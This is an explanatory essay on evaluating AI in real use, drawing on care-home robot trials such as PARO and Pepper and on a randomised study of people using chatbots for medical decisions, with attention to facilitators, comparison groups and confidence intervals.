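# What care-home robot trials teach about evaluating AI in real use

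## The robots, the care homes and the kinds of study

In a care-home robot trial, researchers place a robot in a residential home for older people and record what residents and staff do with it. Researchers have run such trials for about two decades. Many use PARO, a robot seal. Others use toy-like robot cats and dogs, talking humanoids, video-call machines on wheels, or devices that help lift people out of bed.

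These trials are relevant to evaluating AI agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions with tools to reach a goal, with little step-by-step instruction. Developers usually test an agent first on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, run outside the place of use. Once people begin using the agent for real work, somebody has to do a post-deployment evaluation, which measures what the system does and what it changes. With care robots, too, engineers chose the tasks for the first demonstrations, and then a care assistant with several residents to get up before breakfast decided whether to take the robot out of the cupboard at all. The robot seal and the software agent differ in ways that matter for measurement, but busy people with goals of their own end up using both. Finding out how they use a system requires a field trial, a study in the place where the system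 is meant to be used and with the people who would use it.

### Care homes as workplaces

A care home provides rooms, meals and personal care around the clock. Staff work in shifts, so the person who learned on Monday how to start a robot may be off on Wednesday when a resident asks for it. Many residents have dementia. *Dementia in Australia*, from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, reports that 54% of people in permanent residential aged care in Australia in 2021–22 had it. Someone with dementia may not remember last week's session or be able to fill in a questionnaire, so researchers often ask staff to do the rating.

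Care homes have little space, and residents share much of it. In the five Singapore homes described in *Implementation of a Sense of Home in High-Density Multicultural Singapore Nursing Homes*, residents sleep in shared bedrooms. Corner walls, furniture or curtains give each bed some privacy, but everyone in the room can hear a machine that talks at one bedside. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, call care homes and private homes "extreme" environments for robots. In a care home, walkers, wheelchairs, hoists and oxygen stands fill the corridors, and staff keep moving the furniture. Robots need surfaces that staff can wipe down to control infection, and evacuation rules limit where a large machine may wait or dock. A home may have a maintenance team, and nurses can reset a device if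 trained, but few homes have anyone on site who can repair a robot. Even a soft toy with a motor needs a shelf, a charger and a cleaning routine. Guemghar, Pires de Oliveira Padilha and colleagues (2022), in *Social Robot Interventions in Mental Health Care and Their Outcomes*, include all three among the obstacles they collected from 30 papers.

Staff turnover is another difficulty for these trials. *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes* (Petterson, Winter and colleagues, 2026) used US payroll records and found that by 2022–2023 nearly half of newly hired nursing staff worked fewer than 120 hours, or three weeks of full-time work, in their first 90 days. The figure includes both people who quit early and contract workers who cover odd shifts, but both pose much the same problem for someone planning a robot study. In England, turnover among independent employers across the whole social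 care sector was 24.7% in 2024/25, according to The Care Home Environment's *New report shows adult social care’s £77.8bn contribution*. Only 38% of the English social care workforce has had dementia training, as Dementia Community noted in November 2026 from the sector's annual workforce report. A single training session at the start of a trial therefore reaches some staff who will soon leave, and it competes with more basic training that many still lack.

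### The machines

A social robot helps mainly through interaction, such as company, conversation, games or exercise. An assistive robot helps with a physical or practical task, such as lifting, fetching or remote visits. Researchers draw the line between them in different places. *Barriers and facilitators to the implementation of social robots for older adults* (Koh, Felding and colleagues, 2021) divides social robots into socially assistive robots, pet robots and telepresence robots, whereas Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues put telepresence in a separate class of remotely operated machines. Anyone reading a review of "social robots" should check which machines it covers, since robotic cats and telepresence robots can be counted together.

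PARO is a robot shaped like a baby harp seal. Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology modelled it on animal-assisted therapy, for places where a live animal would be a nuisance or a risk. It is 57 cm long and weighs 2.55 kg, according to *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026). Microphones and touch sensors under the fur let it respond to voices and stroking by moving its flippers, tilting its head, blinking and crying. Over time it learns the name its users give it. It cannot crawl, so it stays on the lap or table where somebody puts it. Of the 30 papers that Guemghar and colleagues reviewed, 12 used PARO, and no other robot appeared in more than two.

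Low-cost robot pets, such as the Joy For All cats and dogs, are battery-powered toys that purr, bark or roll over. They do less than PARO and sell for a small fraction of its price. Pepper is a humanoid about as tall as a seven-year-old, with a wheeled base and a tablet on its chest. Nao is a much smaller humanoid on two legs. Care homes often know it as Zora, its name when it comes with a software package for care work. Both can talk, play music and lead a group through seated exercises. A telepresence robot is a screen, camera and microphone on a wheeled base, which a relative or clinician steers from elsewhere. Some lifting devices take part or all of a resident's weight during a move from bed to chair, and others are frames that care workers wear to protect their backs. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues observe that most robots now in care homes do little or no physical handling.

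### Kinds of study

In a laboratory test, researchers control nearly everything. For *Interaction Matters*, a study of whether touching PARO eases pain and stress, researchers recruited 60 healthy adults aged about 25 through social media and randomly assigned them to a PARO that was switched on or one that was switched off. With that design, a difference between the groups suggests that the robot's behaviour had an effect beyond that of its fur or looks. But the study excluded people with conditions such as chronic pain, major depression and communication disabilities, which would rule out many residents of any care home. For *Social robots in advanced dementia*, by contrast, researchers invited every dementia patient at a public nursing home and day centre, and excluded only those who were severely ill or were afraid of the robot or of the dog it was tested alongside.

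A pilot is a small first study in the real setting. It shows whether the procedure is workable and gives rough numbers for planning a larger study. Koh and colleagues list one from an Irish nursing home that measured people with dementia before and after, with no comparison group. Nobody can tell from this design whether a change came from the robot or from something else, such as a new activities coordinator or a change of season.

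A randomised trial deals with that by letting chance decide who gets the robot, so that the groups otherwise differ only by luck. In a care home it is often impractical to randomise individual residents, because a robot in the lounge is there for everyone. Researchers can instead run a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns whole homes or teams to each group, as an Australian team did with PARO in 28 facilities. Inoue and colleagues randomly assigned six Japanese group homes to either one or three PARO sessions a week. To fit the homes' routine, sessions lasted an hour and fell between lunch and the afternoon snack. Three a week was the most the homes said they could manage, and operational constraints limited the study to a month. The homes did not allow cameras, so the researchers used an audio recorder to check what happened.

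Long-term observation tracks a robot's use for months through interviews, staff diaries or use logs, the system's own records of when and how people use it. It can show whether people keep using the robot, but without a comparison group it gives only weak evidence of the robot's effects. In an ethnography, a researcher spends long periods in the home, watching and talking to people, and learns where the robot is kept, who fetches it and what residents say about it when the project leader is out of the room. Koh and colleagues include one ethnography from Denmark and Finland and another from Japan. An ethnography can explain why people stopped using a robot, but it cannot measure how much the robot affected their mood.

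Randomised trials are a minority in this literature. Guemghar and colleagues counted eight among their 30 papers, whose samples ranged from one participant to 415.

### Efficacy and effectiveness

In medical research, a treatment's efficacy is whether it works under good conditions, with suitable patients and close supervision, and its effectiveness is whether it works in ordinary use. *What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?* (2026) traces the names for the matching kinds of trial, "explanatory" and "pragmatic", to Schwartz and Lellouch in 1967. Exercise research, where people often drop the programme, offers a version of the distinction that is more useful for care robots. *Efficacy, effectiveness, and behavior change trials in exercise research* applies efficacy to the people who received the intervention and effectiveness to everyone who was offered it. If a robot seal calms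 every resident who holds it, but staff bring it out only twice a month, it has high efficacy and very little effectiveness.

Most trials mix the two. The Japanese study, for example, took place in working homes, and staff had instructions to announce the robot and then mostly keep out of the way, which is close to ordinary use. Other features were less typical. The sessions ran to a fixed timetable, residents who disliked the robot did not take part, and there was one PARO for every four or five participants, which is more than most homes would buy.

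Koh and colleagues point out that research projects bring resources with them, so competing demands on staff may never show up in a trial. They also mention that 80% of nursing homes in Denmark had adopted PARO, compared with one dementia care facility in Ireland. The robot and the published evidence were the same in both countries, so the difference must come from something that trials of the robot's effect on residents do not measure.

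### Outcomes, effect sizes and intervals

To explain the statistical terms, this section uses a small invented example in which researchers randomly assign 64 residents to robot sessions and 64 to usual care, the care they would have received without the study. Usual care typically includes some activities. At the Italian day centre in *Social robotics to support older people with dementia*, it consisted of cognitive training, painting, cooking, gardening and music, so it is harder for a robot to improve on usual care there than in a home where the television is on all afternoon.

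After ten weeks, staff rate each resident's agitation from 0 to 100. This rating is the outcome, the measure the trial uses to judge the robot. It averages 36 in the robot group and 40 under usual care, a difference of 4 points. Whether that is large depends on how much residents' ratings vary. If the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 10 points, the standardised effect size is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4. Dividing by the spread lets researchers compare trials that used different scales, but it doesn't show whether anyone in the home would notice a 4-point difference.

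A different sample of 128 residents would have given a slightly different answer. The standard error measures this variation and is 10 × √(1/64 + 1/64), or about 1.8 points. Two standard errors either side of the estimate give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 7.5. If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true difference. With only 16 residents in each group, the interval would run from about −3 to 11. Researchers could not distinguish a useful robot from a useless one with an interval that wide, so it would be a mistake to report the result as "no effect". The calculation also treats residents as independent of one another. When researchers assign whole homes to each group, the interval is usually wider because people in the same home tend to resemble each other.

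Pilot trials are often too small to estimate an effect precisely. Inoue and colleagues planned their trial from a pilot with ten participants, in which the groups differed by 1.04 points on a symptom score with a standard deviation of about 2.1. They used the resulting effect size of about 0.5 to calculate that they needed 147 people. But if the ten were split evenly, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 4. An estimate that imprecise is a weak basis for choosing a sample size, though planners often have nothing better.

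### From simulation to long-term deployment

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues divide the evaluation of a care robot into four stages: simulation, laboratory trials, pilot studies and long-term deployment. In simulation, developers run the software in virtual apartments or on recorded data. They can see how quickly a robot recovers after losing track of its position, or how much clutter slows it down, without putting residents at risk. Good results justify a laboratory trial but don't prove that the robot is reliable. The video datasets for fall detection, for example, are small and consist of staged falls. A benchmark for AI agents belongs at about this stage. In the laboratory, representative users interact with the robot under supervision, and the team checks the emergency stop, the distance at which the robot halts in front of a person, and the procedure for handling common faults.

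A pilot puts the robot into a care home for weeks or months, so the team can see whether it fits the routine, how many false alarms staff answer, and whether residents understand how to switch off the microphone. Long-term deployment reveals missed dockings, dropped network connections and upkeep that a short study avoids. It also runs long enough for the team to distinguish lasting value from a novelty effect, a response to newness that fades as people get used to the system.

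Some questions can be answered only once the robot is in a home. A pilot can begin to show whether a care assistant will fetch the robot on a morning when two colleagues are off sick, what she will leave undone to make the time, and who will charge it. Only a long deployment can show whether residents still want the robot in the sixth month, or whether anyone uses it once the nurse who championed it has left. The answers depend on the staff and the rota as much as on the robot, so a simulation could provide them only if somebody already knew how the staff would behave.

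The stages do not correspond exactly to the kinds of study. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues see long-term deployment as the opportunity for randomised trials, yet the Japanese trial was randomised and lasted a month, the length of a pilot. Randomisation helps researchers separate the robot's effect from other causes, but they also need a long enough study to avoid mistaking novelty for benefit. A study can easily have one of these safeguards without the other.

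There is also a case against taking the stages strictly in order. Koh and colleagues cite the argument that studying implementation only after trials have confirmed a benefit adds to the delay between discovery and use, and they want researchers to study implementation and benefit together. The four-stage scheme can partly address this, because Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues want teams to use a core set of measures at every stage, including near misses, false alarms per resident per day, staff workload and the time a robot takes to recover from a fault. A team that has timed recoveries in the laboratory can then see how much longer they take when a night-shift assistant restarts the robot.

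## Deciding what is being tested: the machine alone or the machine with its helpers

Most things an evaluator could measure in a care home depend on people as well as on the robot. If a night-shift assistant has to restart the robot, the recovery time depends partly on her. A calm afternoon may come from the robot, from the person who brought it in, or from both. The first design choice is therefore the unit under test, meaning the exact machine, people and arrangements that the results will describe. A home deciding whether to buy a robot needs results for the robot when used by its own staff. Many trials have instead tested a robot together with a researcher who provided facilitation, which means starting, steering or explaining the system during use.

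### Ten weeks with Pepper

*Exploring Human-Robot Interaction with the Elderly* (Carros, Meurer and colleagues, 2020) describes a course the researchers ran with the humanoid robot Pepper in a German care home of 119 residents. Twice a week for ten weeks, a small group sat in a semicircle for 45 to 60 minutes while Pepper played song quizzes, demonstrated exercises and hosted memory games. The group began with six residents, none with a dementia diagnosis, but one left early on because he could not make out the robot's voice. The researchers also interviewed the residents, four care workers and the home's former manager, 11 people in all. Residents enjoyed the course, and from the second week they followed Pepper's exercises without further explanation.

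Two researchers ran all 20 sessions. One sat with the residents, explained the games, encouraged reluctant residents to join in and moved Pepper from person to person, because the robot could not locate itself in the room. The other sat at the back with a laptop, started each part of the exercise programme and typed in residents' answers when the speech recognition failed, as it often did when several people talked at once. The team also used a smartphone to make Pepper speak unscripted lines, such as inviting a resident by name to play. Pepper could demonstrate an exercise but could not check whether anyone was doing it properly, so the researchers also watched for signs of exhaustion.

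Carros and colleagues concluded that such robots can work in a care home if a person stays in control of them. Their evidence that a person is needed is strong, but it is harder to tell how much the robot contributed, because the residents had grown fond of the team. One resident told the researchers how nice it was that young people did this for the old, and some were in tears when the study ended. The researchers suspect a kind of Hawthorne effect, in which people respond to being studied and to the attention they receive.

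### Hidden operators

In a "Wizard of Oz" study, a person operates part or all of a machine while its users believe it is working by itself, or at least cannot tell when the person steps in. This is useful because designers can find out whether residents would enjoy a robot that understands speech before anyone has built one that can do so in a noisy lounge. But readers may mistake the results for evidence about the robot on sale.

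The residents in the German home knew that people partly controlled Pepper, but not when. Carros and colleagues explain the arrangement in their method section, where they use the term "Wizard of Oz". Their abstract mentions only a moderating person in control of the robot, and a reader could easily assume that this person just switches it on and keeps order. Near the end of the paper, they describe human moderation as "occasionally necessary", although a researcher was at the controls in every session.

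A reader checking for a hidden operator should first search the method section and technical description for terms such as "Wizard of Oz", "teleoperated", "semi-autonomous" and "operator", then count the people in the room and work out what each of them was doing. Even without any of those terms, the researcher at the back with a computer connected to Pepper would have been a strong clue.

Readers can also compare what the robot did with what robots of its time could do. If a paper from 2020 reports fluent conversation with a group of older people and no speech-recognition errors, a person was probably typing the robot's replies. That clue is weaker for recent systems because language models can now converse fluently unaided. Readers therefore depend more on researchers to report how often a person intervened. The most useful figure would be the share of the robot's actions that a person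 triggered or corrected, which Carros and colleagues do not give.

### PARO on a table

An evaluator might try to test the robot alone by leaving it out and standing back. Chang, Šabanovic and Huber came close to this in *Social Shaping of Interactions between Older Adults and the Seal-Like Robot PARO*, a study in a US nursing home. Two or three times a week for three months, they put PARO on a table in the lobby or an open activity area for an hour and watched who approached.

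Residents, staff and visitors usually ignored the robot, PARO. An average of 47 people were in the area during a session, only about nine of them residents. In a typical session, about nine people from all three groups combined looked at PARO, six talked about it and three petted it. Somebody held it roughly once every three or four sessions. Many residents had poor sight or hearing, and the rooms were noisy. One resident walked past PARO for weeks before she noticed it, and was then excited by it. Another liked it from the start but could not work out what it was looking at, and eventually asked whether it was angry with her.

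Residents interacted more with PARO when other people encouraged them. Staff asked the researchers what PARO was, then began showing residents how to pet it. A woman with late-stage dementia and severe hearing loss showed no interest until a staff member showed her how. Later her family encouraged her too, and other residents at the table joined in. Residents also learned from one another. A newcomer told a woman who was chatting to PARO that she was a nut, but after the woman left, the newcomer went over and asked the robot who it was.

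This trial tested PARO in a busy room where facilitation was optional. It still did not test the robot alone, because researchers put PARO out and explained it to staff who asked. Low use on a lobby table is also weak evidence about what PARO can do elsewhere, such as on someone's lap in a quiet room. The Japanese group-home trial, with staff mostly in the background, falls between the German and American arrangements.

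### The woman with the dog

More than 400 Danish nursing homes bought PARO robots, but most of the robots were unused, according to a 2018 report cited in *The Woman with the Dog* (Felding, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). For the paper, Felding did five months of fieldwork in a public home for about 60 people with dementia. The home had owned two PAROs since 2007. One had stopped working after somebody put it in a washing machine, and the other sat in a locked office and would not turn on. The municipality had supplied robotic cats and dogs in 2021, but Felding needed help from experienced staff to find them in residents' closets, an attic storeroom and a locked office.

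After 11 days of fieldwork over seven weeks, Felding began carrying the robots herself, with the staff's encouragement. She became known as "the cat lady" or "the woman with the dog", and some staff thought she worked for the manufacturer. One resident thought she was meowing and angrily told her he was tired of it, so she muted the robot cat. Another, who was allergic to cats, agreed to hold the robot after hearing that it was mechanical, then shouted that it itched, and Felding took it away at once. Felding and colleagues conclude that nobody can separate the robots from their facilitator in these encounters.

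The fieldwork therefore describes two different combinations of pet robots and helpers. For the first seven weeks the helpers were the home's own staff, and the robots played no part in daily life. After that the helper was a researcher who, unlike the staff, had time to sit down. The pandemic and a recent nurses' strike had made staff shortages worse than usual, so the early weeks may understate what the home could manage in a better year. But staff shortages are one of the main reasons for buying care robots. When Felding told two staff members that the robots did not work without facilitation, they were visibly disappointed, and one replied that doing without employees "was kind of the whole point".

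A larger trial can have the same limitation. *Factors Affecting Implementation of Socially Assistive Robots in Long-Term Care Facilities* (Tate, Maxwell and colleagues, 2024) reports on a randomised trial in 17 US facilities. Sixty residents, in pairs, attended 16 sessions each over eight weeks, half with an animal robot and half with a humanoid. Trained research staff ran every session. The trial is well suited to finding out how pairs of residents respond to robots under skilled guidance, but it doesn't show managers what care assistants would do with the same robots. Adding more homes would not change this, because outside research staff would still run the sessions.

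Tate and colleagues report dropped internet connections, broken equipment, speakers at the wrong volume, noise, and competing demands that interrupted the schedule, even though trained people were in charge. Care staff working alone would probably face all of these problems and have less time to deal with them.

### What to report about the helpers

A sound trial can include a facilitator. If a home intends to pay for one, the robot with a facilitator is the right thing to test. But the evaluator has to describe the helpers as carefully as the machine, and can do so by answering four questions.

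- Who starts the system? Starting includes finding it, charging it and bringing it to the resident. At the end of a day's fieldwork, staff in the Danish home usually told Felding to lock the robots in the office, because they remembered the ruined PARO. Once locked away, the robots seemed to be forgotten. The report should give the starter's job and training, and say whether the research team paid for the time.
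- Who rescues it? When a German resident asked Pepper whether it was happy to be back, the robot replied that it had not understood, and when she repeated the question it gave the same reply. A helper who rephrases the question at that point has changed the result. Evaluators should count each time somebody repeats an instruction, enters an answer, restarts the machine or takes it away.
- Who chooses the moment? Pepper's sessions had a fixed day and time. Felding could offer the dog when a resident seemed receptive, which probably makes success more likely. A report should state whether sessions followed a timetable or somebody's judgement, and how many the team skipped.
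- Who is absent after the study? Care workers attended the early Pepper sessions, but after the third they only looked in now and then, and used the time for other residents. On paper this is time saved, yet two researchers were supplying the labour. When they left, the home could not keep the activity going. The former manager thought it would need trained staff, and that the people then in the social service were not comfortable with technology.

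The answers can change during a study, as they did in Denmark and Germany, so an evaluator should record them for each session. Somebody can later use the same record to add up the hours of staff support.

### People using chatbots for medical decisions

Evaluators of AI systems face the same choice, and medicine offers the best-documented example. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control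 group, whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS one. Each group produced 600 responses.

Given the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using those models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing the action and worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

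Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations to see where the information went missing.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action when given the whole scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

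Some of the loss occurred because people left out information the model needed. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes one participant who mentioned severe stomach pains but left out details of their severity, location and frequency that pointed to gallstones, and the model suggested indigestion.

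More information was lost between the models' replies and the participants' final answers. The replies included a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations or more, but only about a third of final answers did. The replies suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they picked out the right suggestions only slightly better than chance.

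The study's design limits what these numbers show. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so a model that offered a long list had an advantage over a person who wrote down one or two. That may inflate the gap in identifying conditions, but it cannot explain the much smaller gap in choosing a course of action, where each answer was a single option. The participants were also paid volunteers imagining an illness, so this was a randomised experiment with real users but not a field trial. When a technical fault kept two of the models from replying, the researchers replaced 98 participants. That is reasonable in a study of advice, but it means the results don't cover what happens when a chatbot fails to reply.

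The high scores for "models alone" also involved a helper, someone who had already turned a worried person's experience into an orderly written case. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) introduces the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between such a case and what a patient brings to a consultation. Doctors close that gap by taking a history. The paper cites a classic outpatient study in which the diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final one in 66 of 80 new patients. In a benchmark built from written cases, whoever wrote the case has already done much of the history-taking for the model, similar to how the researcher at the laptop helped Pepper.

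Replacing the human user with a second model does not solve the problem. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and they struggled with different scenarios. Their scores on the course of action were only weakly related to those of real users. They also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten attempts were right or all ten were wrong. A simulated user can help developers find faults cheaply, but the test then evaluates how two models interact, rather than how a model and a person do.

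### Would better models or interfaces close the gap?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and models have improved a great deal since, so the results may be out of date. The researchers accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but doubt that the gain would necessarily reach users. Their figures support this doubt, because models given the full scenario already named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. More medical knowledge could raise that figure by only about five percentage points. Most of the loss in accuracy happened in the conversation between user and model. To make a large difference, a newer model would have to get more information from the user or explain its advice better.

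Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the same experiment with current models. The closest study is a Chinese randomised trial whose registry entry dates from November 2025. According to Veeva's listing, members of the public read one of 48 short cases, make a first guess, and then use either the DeepSeek model or a search engine. The added first guess lets the researchers see whether the help improved or worsened each person's answer. The main outcomes in Syfrah's copy of the entry are whether the person's top three diagnoses include the correct one and whether the person chooses the right level of care, so this trial also scores the person using the tool.

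A better interface may be more promising than a more knowledgeable model. Andrew Bean told The Star that users should not have to craft the perfect question and that chatbots should ask follow-up questions, as doctors do. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested that idea on people with symptoms of their own. They randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a Google health agent. One version let the user lead the conversation, while the other four drew out more information with either standard medical questions or questions the agent chose. Among people who reported a diagnosis from a clinician, the four interviewing versions were on average 27.57% more accurate than the user-led one, which suggests that an interview can recover much of what users would otherwise leave out.

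Breda and colleagues counted a success when the agent's five suggested diagnoses included the right one, but they did not score what the user then believed or did. In the Oxford experiment, people often left a correct suggestion from the conversation out of their answer, and a better interview might not fix that problem.

Clarifying questions might even make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or renting a flat. Half of them answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task, such as a budget limit. People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking and accepted more recommendations unchanged, including faulty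 ones. They were especially likely to miss an error in the part of the decision that a question had covered. The stakes were much lower than in medicine, and people with frightening symptoms may check more carefully. Still, an evaluator who measured only satisfaction would have missed the drop in checking and judged the questions an improvement.

Expert users have a related problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), doctors answered medical questions first unaided and then with a model's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose, which shows that people can benefit from a model's knowledge, but they also relied on the model when it was wrong. To find out whether a new interface closes the gap for the public, evaluators therefore need to measure how often people act on good advice and how often they reject bad advice, neither of which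 a diagnosis score captures.

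## Choosing what to compare the system with

Even with those two rates, an evaluator could not tell whether a chatbot had helped, because people also get good and bad advice from search engines, relatives and pharmacists. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, the scores were middling, and only the comparison with the control group showed that the chatbots had not helped.

Researchers can compare a robot with usual care, or they can use an active comparison, in which the control group gets a simpler substitute, such as a plush toy. The choice can determine whether the robot looks useful, as a large Australian trial with both kinds of control group shows.

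### The Australian PARO trial

Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, enrolled 415 residents with dementia in 28 care homes around Brisbane. They randomly assigned nine homes to the robotic seal PARO, ten to a plush toy and nine to usual care. The toy was a PARO with its robotic features disabled.

Three afternoons a week for ten weeks, a research assistant handed each resident either the PARO seal or the toy, repeated a set introduction, and came back 15 minutes later to collect it. In between, nobody encouraged the resident or suggested what to do. Moyle and colleagues say that all earlier PARO studies had used a person to facilitate, which made it hard to separate the robot's effect from the helper's. Their own trial removed that help during the sessions but still relied on a research assistant to start each one. Because the assistant came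 so regularly, residents received an average of 25.8 of the 30 planned PARO sessions, or 24.1 of the 30 toy sessions. The staff of the Danish home in the previous section did not run sessions nearly as regularly.

The assistants filmed each resident for half an hour at baseline, in weeks 1, 5 and 10, and in week 15, five weeks after the sessions ended. During the ten weeks, films of the PARO and toy groups covered the 15 minutes before a session and the session itself. Coders measured how much of the time a resident engaged with the object or showed a particular emotion, and the researchers subtracted the score before the session from the score during it. Care staff also completed a 14-item scale on how often the resident had been agitated over the previous two weeks.

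The table shows the differences between groups over the ten-week intervention, with 95% confidence intervals. It has no usual-care figure for engagement because residents receiving usual care had no object to engage with.

| Outcome | PARO minus toy | Toy minus usual care | PARO minus usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual engagement | 13.06 (9.06 to 17.05) | | |
| Verbal engagement | 3.61 (0.81 to 6.40) | | |
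| Pleasure | 0.79 (−0.15 to 1.74) | 0.32 (−0.45 to 1.10) | 1.12 (0.29 to 1.94) |
| Neutral expression | 0.50 (−1.86 to 2.86) | −3.58 (−5.91 to −1.26) | −3.09 (−5.72 to −0.45) |
| Reduction in filmed agitation | 1.28 (−1.66 to 4.21) | 2.05 (−0.48 to 4.57) | 3.33 (0.86 to 5.79) |
| Staff-rated agitation (lower is better) | −0.99 (−5.76 to 3.78) | −0.90 (−5.92 to 4.11) | −1.89 (−5.81 to 2.02) |

Residents looked at PARO much more than at the toy (a standardised effect size of 0.61) and engaged with it somewhat more in words (0.29). Mood and agitation did not differ significantly between the two. Compared with usual care, PARO slightly increased pleasure (0.20) and slightly reduced agitation recorded on video (0.12). Usual care was also an undemanding comparison, since Moyle and colleagues describe residents outside the sessions as mostly sitting, lying down, asleep or walking about aimlessly.

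In each column, apart from rounding, PARO's advantage over usual care equals the toy's advantage over usual care plus PARO's advantage over the toy. For filmed agitation, the toy's 2.05 points and PARO's further 1.28 make up the total of 3.33. On these estimates, a seal that did nothing would have given residents about three-fifths of the calming effect. For pleasure, the robotics accounted for most of the effect, about 0.8 of the 1.1 points. The intervals are too wide for anyone to rely on either split. The results also don't show that PARO calms residents and the toy does not. PARO's result was significant against usual care and the toy's was not, but testing that claim requires comparing PARO directly with the toy, and that comparison was inconclusive.

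The toy's only significant benefit over usual care was a reduction in neutral expression, and even that is doubtful. The toy group already showed less neutral expression than the usual-care group in the baseline films, before anyone had received a toy. The difference was 3.64 points, about the same as during the trial.

### How the results changed over the weeks

Residents showed more pleasure with PARO than with usual care, by 6.6 points in week 1, 4.1 in week 5 and 2.2 in week 10. PARO's advantage over the toy was 5.5, 1.6 and 1.2 points in the same weeks, and only the week 1 difference was statistically significant. The ten-week estimate of 1.12 points over usual care is lower than all three weekly figures, so it cannot be a simple average of them, and the weekly figures better show how the response faded. Residents also spent less time looking at either object as the weeks passed, but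 the gap in visual engagement between PARO and the toy stayed at 11 to 14 points, so the robotic features kept attracting attention after most of the extra pleasure had gone.

The PARO group showed more anger than the usual-care group in weeks 1 and 5, by about one point each time, and more than the toy group in week 5. The researchers reviewed the films and found that a few residents were responsible and that none was angry with the seal itself. They were angry because PARO had interrupted something they were doing, other residents kept handling it, or the assistant had taken it away. Moyle and colleagues still call anger a possible adverse effect. The toy sessions involved the same interruptions and removals, so the week 5 difference may mean that residents minded losing the working seal more, but the interval for that difference starts at 0.01, barely above zero. *Using a therapeutic companion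 robot for dementia symptoms in long-term care* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2019), a companion paper, describes five PARO users in more detail. It treats giving and retrieving the robot as an ethical issue and reports that the same person could respond differently from session to session.

By week 15, the differences between groups had mostly disappeared. The only significant one was that the toy group showed less pleasure than the usual-care group, and chance alone would produce about one such result in 21 comparisons.

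The staff-rated scale showed no significant difference between any of the groups, but many staff did not complete it, and the published scores cover only 209 of the 415 residents. The scale also covers two weeks, while the film covers 15 minutes with the seal. A resident could easily be calmer during the session without being calmer over the two weeks.

*Effect of a robotic seal on the motor activity and sleep patterns*, by Moyle, Jones and colleagues, reports movement data collected with armbands in the same trial. Daytime steps fell by 269 more in the PARO group than under usual care, but the difference from the toy group was not significant. At night, movement in the PARO group differed significantly from the toy group but not from usual care. Sleep did not differ between the groups. With only one comparison group, an evaluator's findings about PARO's effect on movement would have depended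 on which group they chose.

Neither result is strong. Only 175 residents wore the armband long enough by day, and 280 by night. The groups also started far apart. At baseline, residents in the PARO group averaged 323 daytime steps and those in the toy group averaged 149, but by week 10 both groups averaged just under 160. A few unusually active residents returning to their normal levels could explain much of the PARO group's fall.

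The researchers in the trial had each person who collected or coded data work on only one group, to keep them unaware of the others. If the coders for one group were stricter, the difference would look like an effect of the robot. Agreement between coders was very high, so this is probably a minor problem. Giving each coder films from all three groups would have avoided it, but coders would then have seen which seals moved, which could also have biased their coding.

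### Separating the robot from the attention

Comparing the robot with usual care measures the effect of the whole package, which is what a home would be buying if it also paid somebody to bring the robot round. Comparing the robot with the toy measures what the robotics add. Comparing the toy with usual care is harder to interpret, because residents in the toy group received both something soft to hold and a short visit from a person. Filming is unlikely to explain any difference between those two groups, since the assistants recorded the usual-care group about as often as the others. To separate the effect of the object from that of the visit, the trial would have needed a fourth group that received visits without a seal.

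*Social interaction during dog and robot group sessions* (2021) describes a Dutch study of eight weeks of group sessions in nursing homes with a dog, a robot or only a human facilitator. In all three groups, residents interacted more with the person running the session, but not with one another. An evaluator who had tested only the robot might have counted that interaction as a benefit of the robot.

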